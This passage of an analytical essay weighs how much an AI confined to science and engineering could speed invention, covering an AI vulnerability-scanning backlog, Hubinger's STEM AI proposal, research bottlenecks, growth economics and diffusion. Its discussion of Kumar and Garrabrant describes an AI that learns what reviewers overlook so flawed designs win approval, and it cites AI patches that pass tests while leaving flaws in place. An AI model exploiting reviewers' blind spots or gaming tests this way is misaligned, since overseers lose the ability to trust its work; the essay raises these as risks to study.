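| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 6,009 |
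| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they checked, so false alarms don't explain why so few flaws have a patch. The checking was slow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the firms had checked 5,008 by 26 August and got through about 20 a day over the next ten weeks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows the AI added 11,813 possible flaws between 8 September and 2 November, or about 215 a day.

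If a backlog of *B* items shrinks by *r* a day, the last item waits *B*/*r* days. With 31,590 unchecked candidates and 20 checks a day, the last one waits more than four years. Reviewers can check the most serious flaws first, so those need not wait that long. But making the search another ten times faster would only lengthen the queue.

Long waits also waste work. The number of entries Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in the same eight weeks. VulnCheck had warned in September that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

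VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, and calls the project a failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that Anthropic's higher figure of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Even that is only 12 per cent of the reported flaws. The share should rise, though. The number of entries in the ledger nearly tripled between September and November, so many of the reports were probably only weeks old. The count also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and quietly fixed.

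Repair seems to go much faster when the same organisation finds a flaw and fixes it. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Some of those issues may have been trivial, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 629. But Anthropic could assign its own staff to fix them and didn't have to persuade anyone outside the company that each problem was real.

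Volunteers have to read every report before they can decide whether to act on it. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had by November rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six as minor flaws. Cornelißen, who runs his own small AI search for flaws, checks each finding and sends evidence that lets the maintainer reproduce the flaw without having to trust him. Projects have fixed the flaws in 80 per cent of his 120 reports. Many more teams could do this, and AI could prepare much of the evidence.

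AI could also write the repairs, but the models of mid-2026 often did this badly. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. Both had a low rate of complete fixes, often closing only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or adding a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Simpler flaws would have been easier to fix, and both companies have released stronger models since. If newer models can write reliable patches, maintainers will still have to decide whether to accept them, but that should take less time than writing their own.

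Anthropic is also shortening a delay set only by policy. People who report a flaw usually give the maintainers a deadline to repair it before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. The deadlines are shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime (Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). A shorter deadline may lead maintainers to prioritize a repair, but it doesn't give them more hours to work on it. If projects can't work faster, attackers will be able to read about more flaws before anyone has fixed them.

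## What an AI confined to science and engineering could and could not supply

The idea of a science-only AI comes from AI safety research. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls it STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else.

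An AI confined to science and engineering should be much worse at tricking people than one with a detailed understanding of how they behave. Hubinger doesn't think the restriction would be enough to make it safe. A very capable problem-solver might still end up with aims that conflict with people's, and it could build another AI that does consider the outside world.

He also worries that confining an AI to technical problems could severely limit its uses. But he thinks that solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could easily bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, as well as cures for major illnesses. The system could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about people, so it might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

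### Why leave people out

Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the case against AI that models people. Their main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The planners have to decide whether to trust its designs, which look sensible and come with supporting figures. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about planners. But an AI that has also learned what planners like may have produced a design that only looks good.

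Suppose that half of an AI's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Nine out of ten approved designs are then good. If the AI has learned what reviewers overlook, so that 60 per cent of its bad designs get through, only six out of ten approved designs are good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

This advantage matters most when people have to judge a design by reading about it, because a crash test or a year of running a pump gives the same result no matter what the designer knows about the reviewers.

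Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to put such an AI to use. Someone has to turn a useful task into a precise problem that doesn't mention people, and explicit specifications usually leave out things that people care about. A transit system exists to serve passengers, for example, so planners would have to give the AI figures for how far people will walk to a station and how long they will wait. The AI could also learn a little about whoever set a problem, even if the problem is an abstract puzzle.

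No leading AI model in late 2026 fits Hubinger's description. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models' achievements in mathematics and protein design are only indirect evidence of what a science-only AI could do. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, comes closer because its developers trained it on protein data, but it performs only a narrow range of tasks. A broader system would probably need to learn from scientific papers, which people write to convince other people. Some papers, such as those on painkillers, also include what patients said about their pain. Developers could remove much of this information about people, but probably not all of it.

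### Where people come into the missing knowledge

Much of the missing knowledge in the historical cases had little to do with psychology. Tractor makers already knew that farmers wanted an all-purpose machine, and they lacked only a design for one. Elevator engineers could have worked out group control from passenger counts. An AI that knew only these facts about farmers and office workers could have helped with both problems.

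Finding new uses for an invention is partly technical. A science-only AI could notice that a saw used in one industry would cut silicon in another, or that a new alloy would survive inside a jet engine. It would be much less able to guess that people would want to carry a telephone around all day. Similarly, it could use a sales department's estimate of how many units would sell at each price to design the cheapest plant for that output, but it couldn't tell whether the estimate was any good.

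In ergonomics, the fitting of equipment to its users, engineers can give the AI tables of arm lengths and grip strengths so that it can treat the body as a mechanical part. They would find it harder to tabulate where a driver will look when a warning light comes on. Similarly, an AI could work out the best place for every machine in a factory without knowing whether the workers would report a fault to their manager.

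Clinical trials need both scientific knowledge and knowledge of what patients value. An AI could search old data for an early chemical sign that predicts later lung damage. But if a drug preserves some lung capacity and causes daily nausea, patients and doctors have to decide whether that is an improvement.

An AI that is to cure diseases has to study human bodies, so the restriction has to keep it from studying minds. The line between the two is hard to draw in psychiatry. Amodei expects AI to help cure most mental illness through new drugs, better tools for measuring and controlling neurons, computational models of the brain, and behavioural treatment. A science-only AI could work on the drugs and measuring tools. But a computational model of a psychosis is close to a model of a person, and behavioural treatment clearly requires a model of a person.

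### Designing a battery for delivery vans

Suppose a manufacturer wants a cheaper battery for electric delivery vans and has a very capable science-only AI. The work might divide like this:

| Task | Work for the AI | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Set the requirements | Calculate the capacity each route needs | Choose the price and range, and find out how drivers charge their vans |
| Choose the materials | Propose and simulate candidates | Make and test the best ones |
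| Show that it lasts ten years | Plan the tests and predict ageing | Run the tests and decide what warranty to offer |
| Design the factory | Arrange the machines and calculate drying times | Assign jobs, train staff and watch where operators struggle |
| Make it safe | Predict how heat spreads from a faulty cell | Try to set cells on fire, and write instructions that mechanics will follow |
| Sell it | Calculate the cost per kilometre | Negotiate with van owners |

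The size of the battery an electric van needs depends partly on its drivers' habits. A van that travels 150 kilometres a day and uses 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilometre needs 37.5 kilowatt-hours a day. If drivers often forget to plug in overnight, the battery must hold enough for two days, or 75 kilowatt-hours. At $100 per kilowatt-hour, the extra capacity adds $3,750 to the cost of each van. Once someone tells the AI about the problem, it might design a connector that plugs itself in when the van parks. Engineers can sometimes remove a social constraint in this way, without persuading anyone to change a habit.

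Testing would probably take longer than any of the thinking. A battery charged once every working day, 300 days a year, goes through 3,000 charges in ten years. A test machine that charges and empties a cell in three hours needs 375 days to do this 3,000 times. Batteries also age while parked, and chemists speed that up by storing them warm. If the rate of ageing doubles with every 10°C, a cell at 45°C ages four times as fast as one at 25°C, so it ages ten years' worth in two and a half. The AI might learn to predict a cell's life from its first few weeks, but chemists would still need to run some cells for much longer to check those predictions for a new chemistry.

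### How much time the human part would add

Many of the jobs in the right-hand column need not delay the project. Hubinger argues, about a related proposal, that keeping a person involved adds fairly little burden when the aim is a small number of high-quality decisions. Thirty such decisions, at a week each, would add 30 weeks to the battery project only if all other work stopped for each one. People could make most of them while the cells were being tested.

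The delay grows quickly with the number of decisions. An AI that stops 2,000 times and waits half a day for each answer loses 1,000 days. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that a team of AI agents can make thousands of decisions between two human checks, and that reviewing every step would erase much of the benefit. He therefore wants the system to pick out the decisions that need human judgement.

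An AI that knows nothing about people would have difficulty predicting what will bother them. It might choose a cooling fan that runs beside houses at three in the morning, with nothing in its training to indicate that the noise matters. Engineers could give it a list of things to report, such as noise, smell and weight, and add to the list after each complaint. They could also ask an ordinary chatbot to look for these problems. The process would then include an AI that models people, but it need not be the most powerful AI involved.

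Each company that adopts an invention has to make some decisions for itself. A few engineers can settle the warranty on an electric van's battery, but each delivery company has to decide when to retire its diesel vans and who will move the electric ones on and off the chargers at night. Companies can make these decisions at the same time, so they needn't take decades, but a better design won't make a hesitant owner decide.

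### Problems that fit inside a computer

In mathematics, an AI can propose an answer, check it and try again without waiting for anything outside the computer. DeBardeleben uses the field to show how fast research can go under these conditions. In May 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In September it announced a proof that the equations for incompressible fluid flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. It produced the proof with as many as 10,000 AI agents.

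A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot that reasons for longer.

Progress has also been fast on the more practical problem of designing large networks in which each point has a limited number of connections but can reach any other point in a few steps. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 combinations of these limits. From the start of 2026 to 7 October, contributors replaced records 192 times, improving 80 of the entries. DeBardeleben notes that the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the rapid progress, although it began when AI systems for this kind of work arrived.

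If a computer can check one network a second, it can check about 32 million in the 375 days that one set of battery charging tests takes, and each result can guide the next attempt.

Solving a mathematical problem is also only the start of the delay between invention and impact. A data centre could use a better network design quite soon, but a theorem about fluids won't by itself improve a pump. Even within mathematics, other people need time to understand hundreds of new results and decide which are useful. The queue of unrepaired security flaws shows that software has similar delays after the thinking is done.

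### What would become scarce

DeBardeleben asks what would limit science if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything a scientist can do through a computer. He expects four things to become scarce:

- selection, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention
- physical access to laboratories, instruments and materials
- validation, or establishing which claims the evidence supports
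- institutional choice, where someone with authority approves an action and answers for the result

DeBardeleben argues that AI's help is limited wherever a task needs something reasoning can't supply. A model can't look up a measurement nobody has made, and only an institution can provide authority and public legitimacy. This argument is a reply to the objection that capable AI should make selection and validation easier too, since both consist largely of reasoning.

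His reply works well for physical access and institutional choice, but in making it he concedes much of the objection. If the remaining limits on selection and validation are missing measurements and missing authority, selection and validation are hardly separate scarcities. AI is still poor at some of the reasoning involved. DeBardeleben cites an August 2026 test in which models ranked scientific hypotheses and even the best method was far from reliable. Later models may well improve at this, but they can't produce a missing measurement by reasoning.

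His own example suggests how valuable better selection could be. AI agents propose 10,000 materials for an extreme environment, and simulations cut the list to 40. Researchers choose six to make, but there is only enough instrument time for two. Proposing 100,000 materials instead would not increase the instrument time available.

Suppose each material tested on the instrument has a 10 per cent chance of working. Two tests then give a 19 per cent chance of at least one success. If better reasoning about which materials to test raises each one's chance to 40 per cent, two tests give a 64 per cent chance. At the old 10 per cent, reaching 64 per cent would take about ten tests. In this case, better selection helps as much as having five times the instrument time, so AI can ease a shortage of instrument time without more instruments being built.

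That gain depends on the simulations being right. DeBardeleben warns that all the projects on a list may look plausible yet rest on the same mistaken assumption, and he wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could expose it. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has rare instruments and restricted data. That may partly explain why he expects such things to become more valuable, but his argument about measurements doesn't depend on where he works.

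An AI confined to science and engineering would lose little by being unable to make institutional choices. DeBardeleben thinks a person or organisation should answer for important decisions, even if an AI understands people perfectly well, because current AI systems can't be held accountable as an official can.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or a way of editing genes, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

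Amodei gives three reasons. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. And most don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a year, because experiments and equipment take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

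His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists adapted to edit genes. He says scientists had known about it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. But in 1987 they had noticed only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2007 researchers first showed by experiment that these sequences protect bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 they showed how to aim the system at a chosen piece of DNA. So only about five of the 25 years came after researchers had confirmed what CRISPR did.

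An AI might have saved some of the earlier years too, because researchers first guessed the system's purpose by comparing published DNA sequences. But they couldn't have done this until other scientists had sequenced enough viruses. The record of repeated success may also reflect the extra money and better students that a scientist usually gets after making one big discovery.

The AI that Amodei has in mind designs things, but it also directs people, orders materials and runs experiments through laboratory robots. He says explicitly that he means more than a tool for analysing data. A science-only AI could still write an experimental plan for a willing biologist to follow. But people would have to run the laboratories, and unless AI made each experiment much more informative, ten times as many discoveries would need far more laboratory work. Amodei's forecast also includes new treatments,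 such as cures for most cancers, and allows time for the one-year trials he expects for drugs that work well. A science-only AI could design more effective drugs, but people would have to organise the trials.

Critics disagree about how firm the other limits are. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives more weight than Amodei does to human imperfections and to legal and institutional constraints. A participant in an online discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be sure the bottlenecks can't be avoided, given that AI would put more thought into them than civilisation has put into any topic. This is a reasonable point about physical delays, but it applies less to institutional ones if the AI can't negotiate with a hospital or help to rewrite a regulation.

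Advances in biology can sometimes reduce how much cooperation is needed to fight a disease. Amodei notes that malaria patients need treatment each time they catch the disease, while a vaccine that works after one dose would be much easier to distribute. Health workers could also release mosquitoes that can't carry the disease, which would protect people without treating them individually. Residents would still have to allow the release, but they would make one collective decision instead of millions of individual ones.

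Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technologies, because economies involve so many human constraints. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a huge effort in global health, politics and philanthropy. A science-only AI could make health products easier to deliver but do little to organise that effort.

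### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that people overestimate what faster research would do for the economy. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022, and TFP by about 0.8 per cent. Official estimates attribute 0.2 points of that TFP growth to research by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 points for public research, based on a 2023 study that credits it with about a quarter of TFP growth. Research therefore contributes 0.4 points a year, about a fifth of labour productivity growth.

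Around half of the growth came from capital deepening, an increase in equipment per worker. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. They conclude that AI will do more for growth by replacing labour throughout the economy than by replacing researchers.

But research also leads to investment. If engineers had invented nothing after 1988, firms would have run out of profitable machines to buy. In the standard growth model, with labour accounting for 60 per cent of output, each 1 per cent rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by 1/0.6, or 1.67 per cent, because firms respond by adding capital. Including this added capital raises research's contribution from 0.4 points to 0.67, or about 35 per cent of labour productivity growth. The true share may be higher, because new inventions also give managers something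 to learn and competitors something to copy.

Erdil and Barnett accept that the data may understate research's contribution, because firms don't capture all the benefits and researchers often duplicate one another's work, but they think these effects are too small to make research the main source of TFP growth. Growth figures also leave out much of the value of medicine, since a cheap cure could save many lives while adding little to GDP.

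Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology that automated all research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If research went ten times faster and its contribution to growth rose in proportion, that contribution would increase from 0.4 percentage points to 4.

A system that supplied only designs would fall short of that, because much research is physical work. If thinking takes up 40 per cent of research time, Amdahl's law implies that even instant thinking would make research only 1.67 times faster. Research's contribution would then rise from 0.4 to 0.67 points a year, a gain of less than 0.3 points. Where the gain falls between 0.3 and nearly 4 points depends mostly on how far good designs can reduce the number of experiments.

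Erdil and Barnett also examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. A science-only AI could do just two of those six, standardising drug doses and writing papers, because the other four are teaching, applying for grants, conferring with health officials and advising doctors. This count slightly understates what the AI could contribute, because planning a study, which Erdil and Barnett put outside abstract reasoning, includes a good deal of calculation that an AI could do for the person in charge.

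They predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can take over some research first. It has not done the same in laboratory science, which accounts for much more of the research behind new products than mathematics does.

### The case for decades of diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing new methods from developing products and getting people to use them. The later steps need experience in real workplaces, and organisations change slowly.

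An AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The data it used included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the infection. A science-only AI could easily make the same mistake, because avoiding it requires knowing how hospital records are created.

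Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to show that each improvement was safe on the road before the cars could gather data in harder conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI developers may have to repeat this learning in each industry or even each firm.

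Electrification, their main historical precedent, supports their argument less well on the question of designs. They say manufacturers could develop the new factory layouts and ways of working only through experimentation. But missing knowledge probably accounted for about half of the forty-year lag, and an AI that could simulate a factory might have replaced some of the experiments. The new hiring and training practices they also mention are a better example of what it could not have supplied.

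AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not cautious hospitals, determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their employer having decided to adopt it. It argues that people can easily fit such an AI into their work because it is so general and in some ways so similar to a human assistant. It also rejects the idea that learning must take decades, noting that teenagers learn to drive in months.

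Most of this reply would not apply to a science-only AI, which would be much less like a human assistant. A doctor can start using a chatbot during a lunch break, but nobody can adopt a new battery chemistry until a factory makes it. AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where firms need robots or refitted factories. It expects AI to overcome them partly by helping with bureaucracy, which a science-only AI couldn't do.

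Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* considers two other replies that believers in rapid change might make. AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, so firms would not need to reorganise around it, or bold new firms might use it to drive out cautious ones. A science-only AI could not adapt itself to an office, although it could design machines that fit existing factories. Competition would help spread its inventions, because a firm selling a battery at half the price can win customers without explaining how it designed the battery.

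In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the writer Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI was affecting the labour market slowly. Thompson had pointed to average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent. These figures fit slow diffusion so far, but they would look much the same if firms were still in the early, unprofitable part of a J-curve. The critic oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

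If an AI supplied only designs, the resulting inventions would be most likely to take decades to spread where each user has to reorganise, as hospitals and old factories do. Products that replace something people already buy are the least likely to take that long. A van driver would have to change almost nothing to use a cheaper battery of the same size and voltage, so most of the remaining delay would come from testing the battery and building the factories.
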